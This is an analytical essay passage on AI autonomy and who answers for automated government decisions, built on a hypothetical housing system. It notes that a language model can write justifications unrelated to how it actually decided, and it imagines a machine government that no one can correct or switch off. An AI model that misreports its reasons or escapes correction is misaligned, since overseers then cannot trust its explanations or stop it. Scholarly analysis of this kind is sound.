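The first step relies on a distinction between actions and mere behaviour. Chemistry and biology fully explain why a mosquito bites. They can also explain why a person holds their breath to cure hiccups, but there is a second explanation, which is that the person had heard it works. Hooker and Kim call behaviour an action only if it has both kinds of explanation. This lets them avoid the problem of free will, because an action can have entirely physical causes and still be autonomous.

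The argument from reasons to ethics follows Kant. If something is a good reason for one agent, it must be a good reason for any agent in the same position. An agent must therefore be able to believe, rationally, that its reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose the housing system tells tenants that their claims are "under review" when they are not, to reduce phone calls. If every office did this whenever it was convenient, tenants would stop believing the message and call anyway, so the system's reason for lying would no longer make sense. The test does not forbid all lies. Office workers in Amsterdam who lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding would have achieved their purpose even if everyone in their position had lied, since the police would still have learned nothing.

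The test must apply to the real reason for an action, which a machine's detailed rules could easily hide. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance that uses its siren for patients who are not emergencies. Its programmers have written a separate rule for each route and hour of the day, each so narrow that other drivers would never notice if everybody followed it. The real reason for all the rules is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would ignore sirens. Similarly, a housing system could have thousands of rules about postcodes and dates that each look harmless but are all meant to discourage people from claiming.

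The argument does establish that independence and autonomy are different, and that giving a machine more of one need not give it more of the other. It also sets a demanding condition for Kantian autonomy, because the machine would have to produce reasons for its behaviour that somebody could test. Hooker and Kim point out that the output of a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, is a cause of a robot's behaviour and not a reason for it. A language model can now write reasons for every refusal, but they would count only if they actually guided the refusal, and the model can also write a convincing justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

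The argument is a weak guarantee of good behaviour, though, because its conclusion is largely built into its definition of autonomy. A machine that cheats tenants does not refute it, because Hooker and Kim would say that the machine was independent but not truly autonomous. That distinction would not protect the tenants. They accept that independent machines can be dangerous, and say that policymakers should make sure true autonomy accompanies independence. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and Hooker and Kim call it an extremely daunting challenge.

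The second step is also doubtful. If a landlord denies that the roof leaks because he doesn't want to pay for repairs, that reason explains his lie. Hooker and Kim would reply that he is both choosing a policy of lying for everyone and not choosing it, since such a policy would defeat his purpose. But he may want to be an exception, which is unfair and perhaps irrational but still explains what he did.

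Even a machine that passed the test might govern badly. Suppose it refuses every late claim to save money. The policy passes, because every housing office could do the same and still save money. Hooker and Kim also require agents to respect one another's autonomy by not interfering with one another's plans of action. But they add that nobody has to grant a wish merely because someone has it, so it is far from clear that this requirement would help the tenant. Hooker's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, includes a duty to promote other people's welfare, which might help the tenant. The machine would then have to weigh the tenant's welfare against the taxpayers', and citizens disagree about how to do that.

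In the earlier version, Hooker also concludes that people would owe duties to a truly autonomous machine. They could not throw out a household robot just because they wanted a new one, or lock it in a cupboard against its will while it was behaving properly. This would be awkward for a government, which might be unable to scrap a housing system that was autonomous in the Kantian sense when a better one came on the market. Voters could presumably still remove the system from office without harming it, as they can with ministers.

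### The view that machines do not decide at all

Wood and Rebera, by contrast, hold that machines cannot be said to "decide", "choose" or "act", and that they only execute processes according to their programming or construction. On this view, the housing system did not refuse the tenant. The Greek roots of "autonomy" and "automaton" suggest a similar distinction. Spiegel explains that philosophers connect autonomy with *nomos*, or law, and use "automaton" for a thing that moves by itself in ways somebody else has laid down.

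A Singapore court took this line in 2019, in a case Chesterman discusses. Two companies' programs traded cryptocurrency with each other. A fault led one program to trade at 250 times the market rate, and its owner wanted to cancel the trades as a mistake. The result depended on whether the other company had known about the mistake. The judge held that the programs knew nothing, because they had "no mind of their own" and did only what their programmers had told them to do. He therefore looked at what the other company's programmer had known when he wrote the software. The programmer could not have known about a fault that had not yet happened, so the owner of the faulty program lost.

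The judge limited this to programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, and said the law might have to change if a computer ever had a mind of its own. A language model that assesses a tenant's excuse is less predictable than a trading program, but unpredictability alone doesn't show that a machine decides, because a tossed coin is unpredictable too and nobody thinks it decides. Spiegel offers a better reply, arguing that learning systems work more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does, so the boundary between autonomy and automatism is fluid.

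The disagreement is about what deciding requires. If a decision must be free of prior causes, machines do not make decisions, but people may not either. If responding to reasons is enough, some future machine might qualify, and it is hard to say how close present ones come. If deciding requires consciousness or a stake in the outcome, the question may stay open for a long time. A ministry does not have to wait for the answer, because the tenant has lost the money either way. If the machine did not decide to take the money away, the ministry made that decision and used the machine to carry it out.

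### Who answers for the refusal

If calling a machine "autonomous" means only that it operates independently, people remain responsible for what it does. Someone who leaves a bath running is responsible for the flood, even though the tap ran without human intervention.

A machine's freedom to choose its means complicates the question of responsibility but does not make the machine answerable. The ministry might truthfully say that it never expected the system to clear the backlog by refusing incomplete claims. That could reduce its blame for this result, and some philosophers think it can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody fairly can be. But the ministry chose how much freedom to allow and which methods to forbid, and it could have tested the system on incomplete claims first.

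If a machine were autonomous in Kant's sense, responsibility would shift to it. Kant thought that only an autonomous being, one that gives itself its own principles, can deserve blame or punishment. Chiodo suspects that this is part of the word's appeal. She argues that people call machines autonomous, and leave decisions to them, because they want a scapegoat for responsibilities they find hard to bear. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one example, Google displayed the wrong university beside her name and repeatedly rejected her proof in automated replies. The error came from an old page on a former publisher's website, and it disappeared after she spoke to a person there. Many people who have dealt with an automated office will recognise the experience, but it can't show why people in general use automation.

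Hooker does not want to hold even a truly autonomous machine responsible. He has little choice, because if unethical behaviour is never autonomous action, then whoever does wrong has not really acted, and it is difficult to see how they could be to blame. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick pressed much the same objection against Kant in 1888. Hooker accepts the result and proposes to replace blame with incentives, such as strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Strict liability works reasonably well for faulty appliances. It suits a government less well, because a fine on a ministry comes out of taxes, some of them paid by the tenant, and because the tenant is owed an explanation as well as money.

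On the shared view, responsibility depends on how people divided the work, and they can be blamed for the division itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Chesterman, the car's software had determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic driving. It relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies, but had not designed the system to alert her. The police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television programme. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and recommended investigating Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

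If the car was autonomous in itself, the obvious question is whether the car or its driver failed. But if its autonomy was a division of work, we should also ask who gave the hardest task to a person with nothing else to do and left out the alarm. Vasquez may well have deserved blame, but the people who designed her job might have deserved it too.

Ministries design such jobs too. An official who works 1,600 hours a year and must approve a million refusals has less than six seconds for each. The official formally makes the decision on the machine's advice, but could not read the hospital's letter in that time, and whoever set the workload knew this or should have known. It is harder to decide how much of the blame for a wrong refusal should fall on the official, the manager and the supplier, which requires some way of measuring what each contributed.

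### A government with no operator

Shared autonomy requires someone to share it with the machine. Suppose a referendum installs a machine government, and the law creating it abolishes every office that could correct it or switch it off. The machine sets the level of rent support, decides claims and hears appeals.

This government may not be autonomous in the shared sense, because it leaves no tasks for people and so there is no division of tasks between people and machines to describe. It would be independent and have more freedom to choose its means than any system in history. But the Defense Science Board's reassurance that people supervise every system would no longer apply, unless having designed the machine counts as supervising it.

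The operator could instead be whoever authorised the machine, meaning the voters and the parliament that wrote the law. Chesterman describes a precedent in the Montreux Document of 2008, in which a group of governments agreed that a state keeps its obligations under international law when it hires a private military company to fight, and that it may not contract out some tasks at all. By the same reasoning, a parliament that hands housing policy to a machine still owes tenants whatever it owed them before. It cannot use its loss of control as an excuse, because it was wrong to give up control, just as a driver who jumps out of a moving car is responsible for the crash.

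On this answer someone is responsible, but not forever. The voters who set the machine to work kept none of an operator's power to supervise, correct or stop it, and after forty years many of them would be dead. A tenant whom the machine refused support by then might never have voted for it, could not vote against it, and could blame only a previous generation.

None of this rules out full automation, because people can have a substantial role without approving each decision. Parliament could set the objective every year, a court could overturn a refusal, and an independent body could suspend the system and run the old rules in its place. Machines would still form the policy and decide every case, but people and machines would share the autonomy. The risk is that a state keeps an operator in name only, such as a minister who signs an annual report on a system that nobody in the department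 understands. A tenant could reveal this by asking what the minister could have changed about the refusal, and whether there was time to change it before the eviction.

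## How responsibility is divided between operator and machine

Suppose the housing system keeps learning from appeals and has learned that late claims backed by a handwritten letter rarely succeed. Nobody wrote that rule or knows the system follows it. A tenant comes home from hospital and applies late, with a handwritten letter from a ward doctor. The claim is valid, but the system recommends refusal. An official with less than six seconds for each file approves the refusal, and the tenant loses a month's rent support and then the flat.

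If autonomy is shared, responsibility for this refusal depends on how people divided the work. The tenant still has to find someone to answer for it, which is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another.

### The captain and the storm

Johnson, in *Responsibility*, explains the meanings of responsibility with a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told in 1968. A sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship with everyone else aboard. As captain, he had a duty to keep his passengers and crew safe, which is role responsibility. He also caused the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He blames the winter storms, and a storm can be responsible in this sense, although it has no duties. Doctors consider him sane enough to be responsible for his actions, which Hart calls capacity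 responsibility. The courts hold him legally responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property. He is also morally responsible for the deaths, so other people may rightly blame him.

People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A driver who causes a crash by running a stop sign during a heart attack is not to blame for it. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Johnson holds that people are to blame only if they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm.

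In the tenant's case, the system helped to cause the refusal, but it holds no office and, as far as anyone can tell, lacks the capacities that blame requires. The official has both but contributed very little to the refusal. The ministry probably owes the tenant the money. Moral responsibility is harder to assign, because the official had the most obvious duty to read the letter but almost no chance to do so.

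The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that Hart tied responsibility too closely to blame. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), he describes the basic kind of responsibility as the ability to explain oneself, by either justifying an action or excusing it. A man pushed into a bystander by an attacker cannot give reasons for knocking the bystander over, since he was only an object in motion. But if a shout would have prevented the collision, people can sensibly ask why he kept quiet. Similarly, the official cannot usefully explain why they refused this tenant, because they had no time to form a reason, but they may be able to explain why they went on approving refusals for months without telling anyone that the files were going unread.

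Answerability adds to this ability a duty to explain a decision to the people it affects and to accept the consequences if it was wrong. The duty and the ability may belong to different people. For example, the official may have to write to the tenant, while only the supplier's engineers could find out what the system had learned about handwriting.

### Who is the operator?

In government, several people have some of an operator's powers to set a system to work and to supervise, correct or stop it.

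| Who | Power over the refusal | Likely excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Could have withheld approval | Had no time to read the file |
| Agency head | Set the workload and could suspend the system | Never saw the case |
| Minister | Approved the system and its budget | Relied on the agency's tests |
| Legislature | Allowed automated decisions and set the deadline for claims | Makes general rules |
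| Supplier | Built the model and could change it | Did not decide how the agency would use it |
| Voter | Helped to choose the legislature | Had one vote among millions |

In this example the operator is the agency, under its head, who comes closest to having the power to set the system to work, correct it and stop it quickly. The supplier can correct the system but did not set it to work on tenants. The legislature can stop it but may need months. The caseworker can stop one letter but cannot change what the system has learned. Voters are too far from the refusal to count as the operator. In another country the minister's office might set the workload, and the operator would then be different.

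For simpler machines, people have had a workable rule for dividing responsibility between maker and user. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. This applies even to a candle, for which common knowledge serves as the manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The rule works less well for the housing system because any manual that came with it described the system as delivered, before it learned from the agency's appeals.

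Organisations complicate the division further. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers have trained her badly, urge her to use the software in every case and leave her no time to judge candidates herself. She can sincerely say that the software was the fairest method she had, not knowing that it is unsuitable for the post. Her reasons are honest but do not justify the result, and much of the responsibility lies with her managers.

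Loi and Spielkamp divide accountability into responsibility for an action, answerability for it, and exposure to some kind of sanction. They point out that a right to an explanation achieves little if people can use it only against the person who operates the software. For example, a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department but not from its managers or the software company. Suppose the company's chief executive has better principles than the government and builds them into the software. The public may get better decisions, but the officials who must explain those decisions do not understand why the software made them.

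The right remedy for the tenant is therefore an explanation from someone who knows how the agency tested the system and who decided that six seconds was enough, not a letter from the caseworker.

### Measuring the official's share

If the ministry says that an official made the final decision, the tenant might ask how much of it was really the official's. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two researchers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to measure this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of causal responsibility as

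share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, such as payment or refusal, and Y is the machine's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for something certain. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. If the recommendation always settles the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is 0. If the recommendation is no help at all in predicting the outcome, the share is 1. (The general formula takes account of everything the machine observed and calculated, as well as its recommendation.)

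Suppose the housing system recommends "pay" and "refuse" equally often, and an official departs from its advice in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. Half of all claims still end in payment, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The official's share is therefore about 0.29 when they depart from the machine's advice in 5 per cent of cases, and about 0.08 when they depart from it in only 1 per cent. The share also depends on the direction of the departures. If every departure in the 5 per cent case changed a refusal to a payment, the share would be about 0.24. These figures are not the proportion of cases the official decided, since an official with a share of 0.29 still followed the machine in 95 per cent of cases.

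The formula measures how unpredictable the official is to someone who can see the machine's advice. It does not take the official's reasons into account.

| Official's method | Departs from the advice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0% | 0 |
| Reads every file and agrees each time | 0% | 0 |
| Reads every file and corrects errors | 5% | 0.29 |
| Overrules the machine at random | 5% | 0.29 |
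| Tosses a coin for every claim | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

The formula therefore counts random overrides as responsibility, and the official with the highest share is the one who ignores the files and tosses a coin. Douer and Meyer do not discuss such officials. They assume no random noise inside the combined system, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person. In their worked application the person is also perfectly rational, which excludes coin-tossing. Even without that assumption, the formula can be partly defended, because an official who overrules the machine at random does cause some tenants to lose money, and the share is meant to measure causation rather than merit. But the last row of the table is a problem even for a measure of causation, because an official who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome and still gets a share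 of 0.

If used with care, the measure can still identify jobs in which the human has little real influence. Douer and Meyer apply it to an autonomous weapon whose operator sees some evidence that the machine does not. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent. Above three times as good, it is close to zero. The share is low because it is sensible to follow the more accurate machine, not because the operator is lazy. It rises again, to between 40 and 50 per cent in one case, if the machine is set to weigh mistakes very differently from the way the operator does. For the same reason, an official who thought it far worse to refuse a valid claim than to pay a false one would often overrule a system that the ministry had set to save money.

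Requiring the operator's approval before the weapon fires gives the operator the same share of causal responsibility as allowing a veto, at least if time pressure is left out of the calculation. A ministry could therefore replace "the official must approve" with "the official may object" without changing the official's share. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

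The model also predicts behaviour fairly well. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares of human responsibility correlated strongly with both the shares calculated from people's choices and how responsible people felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal. If officials behave the same way, a larger human share may sometimes mean more mistakes.

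### One refusal instead of a thousand

The share of responsibility is an average over many decisions, but the tenant is complaining about one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that nobody can calculate the share for a single event, because one outcome does not show how often other outcomes would have occurred. They instead offer one measure that estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator, and another that estimates how reasonable the decision was given everything the operator knew.

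Their numerical example could apply to a fraud check. A system flags a claim, and the flag alone implies a 72 per cent chance of fraud. The official's own evidence alone implies a 1 per cent chance. A rational official who combines the two puts the chance at 8 per cent and dismisses the flag, but the claim turns out to be fraudulent. About 79 per cent of the information behind the decision came from the official, yet the decision was reasonable because dismissing such flags is right 92 times in 100. The example is a useful reminder not to automatically blame someone for overruling a warning that proved correct.

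A technical weakness of the reasonableness measure is that it depends on the scale of the numbers used for costs and benefits. Multiplying them all by ten changes the score even though the choice is the same. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, this would lower the slightly worse option's score from 0.78 to less than 0.1.

The results are more troubling for the tenant's refusal. The official had seen no evidence except the recommendation, so their share of the information was 0. If the system was usually right, approving its advice was also reasonable. An official who had time to open the letter but chose not to would receive the same scores, because both measures are based on what the person knew, not on what they should have found out.

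An older measure, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, gives the opposite result. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's choice decisive. If an appeal panel of three rejects a claim unanimously, each member has a degree of 1/2, because one other member would have to change sides to make that member's vote decisive. The official who approved the tenant's refusal has a degree of 1, because withholding approval alone would have stopped the letter. These degrees do not have to add up to 1. If a supervisor also had to sign, both signatories would be fully responsible on this measure.

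The official contributed none of the information but could have prevented the harm. No formula can decide how much the official is to blame, because that depends on what the official owed the tenant and could fairly have been expected to do. For the single refusal, these measures mainly direct attention to the agency head, who designed a job in which a person could stop a mistake but had no way to notice it.

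### The gap that Matthias described

Matthias thinks that in some cases nobody is to blame. In his view, a person can fairly be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. He imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, because the technician had too little control, and society bears the loss.

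Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that no human command sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained after landing. His more ordinary example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so he regards them as a feature of the method rather than a product flaw. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

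Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. He rejects the idea of closing the gap by having a person check every result, since anyone who could supply a specialist to check each diagnosis would not need the program. A fully automated government would have the same problem, because it is meant to do without such checks.

On this view, nobody is to blame for the tenant being refused, to the extent that the refusal resulted from what the system learned on its own about handwriting. The state should still compensate the tenant from public funds, as it might compensate flood victims.

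In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow reaches a stricter conclusion about weapons: armies should not use autonomous ones. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that nobody could be if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He thinks it unfair to blame the programmers for choices they could not foresee or control, much as it is unfair to blame parents for what their grown-up children do. He also finds it hard to justify blaming the commander if the weapon really chooses its own targets, and he argues that nobody can punish the weapon itself because it cannot suffer.

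Applied to housing, his argument would forbid the ministry from letting a learning system refuse support. Anyone who broke that prohibition would have to answer to the tenant. The argument does not automatically apply to housing, because it relies on a principle about killing in war. A supporter would need a similar principle for government, perhaps that a state may not take away someone's home unless a person can answer for the decision. Many citizens of a liberal democracy would probably accept that principle for evictions, but fewer would accept a similar one for parking permits.

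### Is there really a gap?

Many philosophers deny that machines create a responsibility gap. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) argues that any such gap would come from people's decision to use machines without knowing how they will behave, not from the machines' complexity. Engineers may be unable to predict each action of a learning system, but they can find out how reliable it is, and somebody decides whether that is reliable enough. In the tenant's case, the agency let the system learn from appeals and never checked what it had learned. The agency head is responsible for that choice, and so is the minister if the minister approved it.

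This reply is convincing when people have been careless. But suppose the agency had tested the system for a year, checked each update and found that it made half as many mistakes as the agency's officials. Suppose the system still refused one valid claim, for a reason no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody was wrong to use the system, so nobody can be blamed for the refusal on that ground. This leaves a responsibility gap, but a much smaller one than Matthias described, because it covers only the mistakes that careful people could not have prevented.

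*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands, which people often confuse with it. In a responsibility gap there is no responsible person to find, whereas in the problem of many hands so many people contributed that it is hard to work out how responsible each of them is. An example of the latter is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was also flawed. The tenant's case, as first described, is mostly a problem of many hands too. The agency head set an impossible workload, somebody failed to inspect what the system had learned, and the official kept quiet. An investigation could establish a good deal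 about each of them.

Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new kinds of technology. After the refusal, they might demand reasons from the designers, a correction from the agency and a change in the system, and all of this would count as holding someone or something responsible. This fairly describes a good complaints procedure. But people can also use that flexibility to blame whoever is easiest to blame, so the practice needs an independent standard of fairness.

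Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), where he asks those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why it would matter. People already live with accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as a landslide that destroys a house after a competent survey. If the tenant's refusal was unavoidable, Königs's questions suggest treating it like such an accident, so that the ministry repairs the damage and the search for a culprit ends.

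Unlike a landslide, the refusal came in the state's name, on the ministry's letterhead, and took away something the law had promised. The tenant may have to accept that nobody was to blame, but somebody still owes them an explanation, a corrected decision and the month's rent. It would be much worse for a government if nobody had to answer for such a decision than if nobody could be blamed for it.

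### Can the ministry itself be responsible?

*Responsibility incorporated*, by the neo-republican philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that an organisation can be at fault even if none of its members is seriously to blame. In one case, an official inquiry found that a ferry company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish. Pettit thinks it can make good sense to hold the company fully responsible in such a case, even though each of its members has some excuse.

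Companies and states are agents that are not human beings, and people already hold them responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List suggests that an AI system might one day be a responsible agent too. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if designers make them capable of moral agency or if some person or organisation takes on liability for what they do.

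Under such an arrangement, the ministry is responsible for the refusal. It must correct the decision and pay compensation, even if each of its employees did what their job required. This suits the tenant, since a ministry has money and outlasts any official. But a ministry cannot feel shame, and collective responsibility works badly if it protects the people at the top. Citizens still need to know who had the authority to change the workload, because a ministry can apologise for it every year without changing it.

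An organisation and its leaders can both be responsible for the same failure. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and two heads of its equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether the resignations were justified, because such systems produce many false alarms. Perhaps nobody could fairly have blamed the chief executive for missing one warning among so many, but he had agreed to answer for the bank's controls when he took the job.

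### Designing control so that someone can answer

A more practical response is to prevent the gap by designing systems that stay under meaningful human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have given the best-known account of what this requires. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains its two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designed the system or works with it must properly understand what it can do and the moral significance of its effects.

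A thermometer tracks temperature and not humidity, because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature whatever the humidity. The housing system was supposed to track whether tenants had a good reason for being late, but it had started to track how doctors wrote their letters, so it failed the first condition. It also failed the second, because nobody understood what it had learned. The official's signature could not make up for either failure. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, stresses that a person can be in the loop, and even make a real causal contribution, without having meaningful control.

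On this account, the tenant's question becomes who understands the system well enough to explain its refusals, and the agency should have answered that before it sent the first letter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for. First, the system should have an explicit limit on the morally serious situations in which it may operate, so the agency might exclude all claims that mention a hospital. Second, people and machine should have compatible pictures of the task. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, what the machine does should be clearly linked to people who know that they are responsible for it.

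With these properties in place, the person at the end of the link answers for the refusal. In a well-run agency, that person would be a senior official with time, training and the power to suspend the system. Requiring responsibility to match authority also protects the caseworker, because it would be unfair to make someone answer for a system they could neither understand nor change.

The phrase "at least one person" makes the tracing condition too weak for a government. An engineer at the supplier could meet the condition by understanding the system perfectly and caring about its effects. But the tenant has no contract with the supplier and no vote over it, and may never learn the engineer's name. The person who understands the decision must also have a public duty to reply, or work for someone who does.

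### When nobody should have to carry the blame

John Danaher, who had earlier worried that opaque algorithms would undermine legitimacy, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when every option wrongs somebody. Suppose one flat is free and two families have equally strong claims to it. The official who chooses between them may lie awake over the family that lost, even if the choice was fair. People cope with such decisions by pretending there was no real conflict, accepting the burden, or passing the decision and its burden to somebody else. Passing the decision to a machine could reduce human suffering, because the machine doesn't suffer.

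Officials who deal with desperate people burn out, and there is some value in sparing them part of this strain. A lottery would also do this, and is easier to understand than a machine. But an official who finds a choice unbearable may tell the minister that the town needs more flats. If a machine makes the choice instead, ministers may hear about the shortage less often.

Danaher's argument does not excuse the refusal of the tenant's claim. The refusal was a mistake rather than a tragic choice, since paying a valid claim would have wronged nobody, and somebody should answer for it in the usual way. The argument also leaves parliament responsible in the case of the single flat. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for choosing one family over the other, but people decided how many flats to build and whether a machine should choose between the families.

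### Responsibility as a role that machines share

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, argue that machines as well as people can have responsibility. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that responsibility is a role a society assigns to encourage good behaviour and discourage bad. If that is all responsibility is, a society can give a machine a share of it without first settling whether the machine has free will or a mind. Responsibility then comes in degrees and spreads across a network of designers, users, regulators and machines. People are responsible for designing, supervising and updating the system, and the system is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically.

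One attraction of this view is that it looks forward. After the refusal, the network would find out why the system distrusted handwriting, correct it and reopen similar claims. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues also note that machines act too fast for people to supervise every step, so they suggest adding AI systems that monitor other systems and alert human operators to unusual behaviour. A monitor that compared refusals of handwritten and typed letters might have caught the problem in a week. (Spreading duties has risks of its own, since teams of AI agents can each leave the checking to another.)

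On this account, the machine shares responsibility for refusing the tenant, but Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues say that the people who create, deploy and regulate such systems remain ultimately responsible. It is unclear what the machine's share adds. If those people are still as responsible as before, the machine's share is a useful label for the part that needs repair, and engineers could call it a fault. But if it reduces their responsibility, the tenant loses something, because the machine cannot fulfil its share.

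A machine cannot take responsibility for a wrong because it cannot do most of what people expect of someone who answers for one. It cannot be punished in any sense that matters. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains that praise and blame have a point only if they can affect their target, mentally or physically, and that they cannot affect present machines. The chapter leaves open whether they could affect future ones. It describes a scientist replacing a person's nerve cells with microchips, one at a time, to show that a machine in pain is not obviously absurd. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

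A machine cannot apologise. A language model can write a letter of regret, but an apology matters because the person making it recognises the wrong and minds having done it. Battaglia argues that machines cannot do this because they cannot recognise others as moral equals or respond to blame with justification or remorse. A machine cannot resign either. A minister who resigns gives up something they value and admits that they did not meet the duties of the office. An agency could switch a system off, but the system would lose nothing, and the supplier might install the next version the same day.

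Retraining improves a machine's behaviour far more reliably than disgrace improves a minister's, and a functionalist could argue that these rituals exist to improve behaviour. But the tenant also wants to hear from the state that it was wrong to refuse the claim, and retraining the system doesn't provide that. Nor does it give the agency head the reason they need to care about the next tenant's letter.

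A government could meet the objection by having a person accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Technology and Society quotes a proposal that the owner of an artificial agent should assume responsibility for everything it might do on the owner's behalf, without having to approve each action. Parliament could require the same of the holder of a named office. The head of the housing agency, for example, would accept responsibility on taking the job for every refusal the system issued, including those nobody could have foreseen. When the tenant complained, the agency head would have to find out what had happened, explain it, pay the arrears and offer another home if the flat was no longer available. Blame would be a separate matter, depending on how carefully the agency had tested the system and how much time it had given its staff.

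This arrangement would be compatible with full automation, but it would be fair only if the agency head had the power to correct a refusal, change the workload and shut the system down. Without those powers, the agency head would be in no better position than the caseworker with six seconds.

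## Whether human oversight works, in law and in practice

When governments automate decisions, they usually promise that a person will stay in charge, which seems to make that person responsible for the result. That person can provide real oversight only if the law lets them change the decision and they notice when the machine is wrong. The law grants this power in some cases but not others, and most research on whether people notice the machine's errors is discouraging.

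### A right to more than software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of rent support clearly does.

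According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, automated decisions are lawful with the person's express consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises them. Governments will mostly rely on legal authorisation, because a parliament can write the exception itself. The law must include suitable safeguards, which may include a right to have a person intervene. A ministry could therefore let software refuse a tenant if parliament had passed such a law and the tenant could ask a person to review the decision.

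If the word "solely" is read literally, the article stops protecting the tenant once an official clicks "approve", even if the official had only six seconds for the file. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when they accept or reject customers. By the same reasoning, a housing system's recommendation would probably count as a decision if officials almost always followed it. Britain's version of the law, in *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Someone must still decide whether a six-second review can be meaningful.

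The EU may still change the wording of Article 22, because the European Commission proposed a new version in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft by the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the package now goes to negotiations. The existing article applies until those end.

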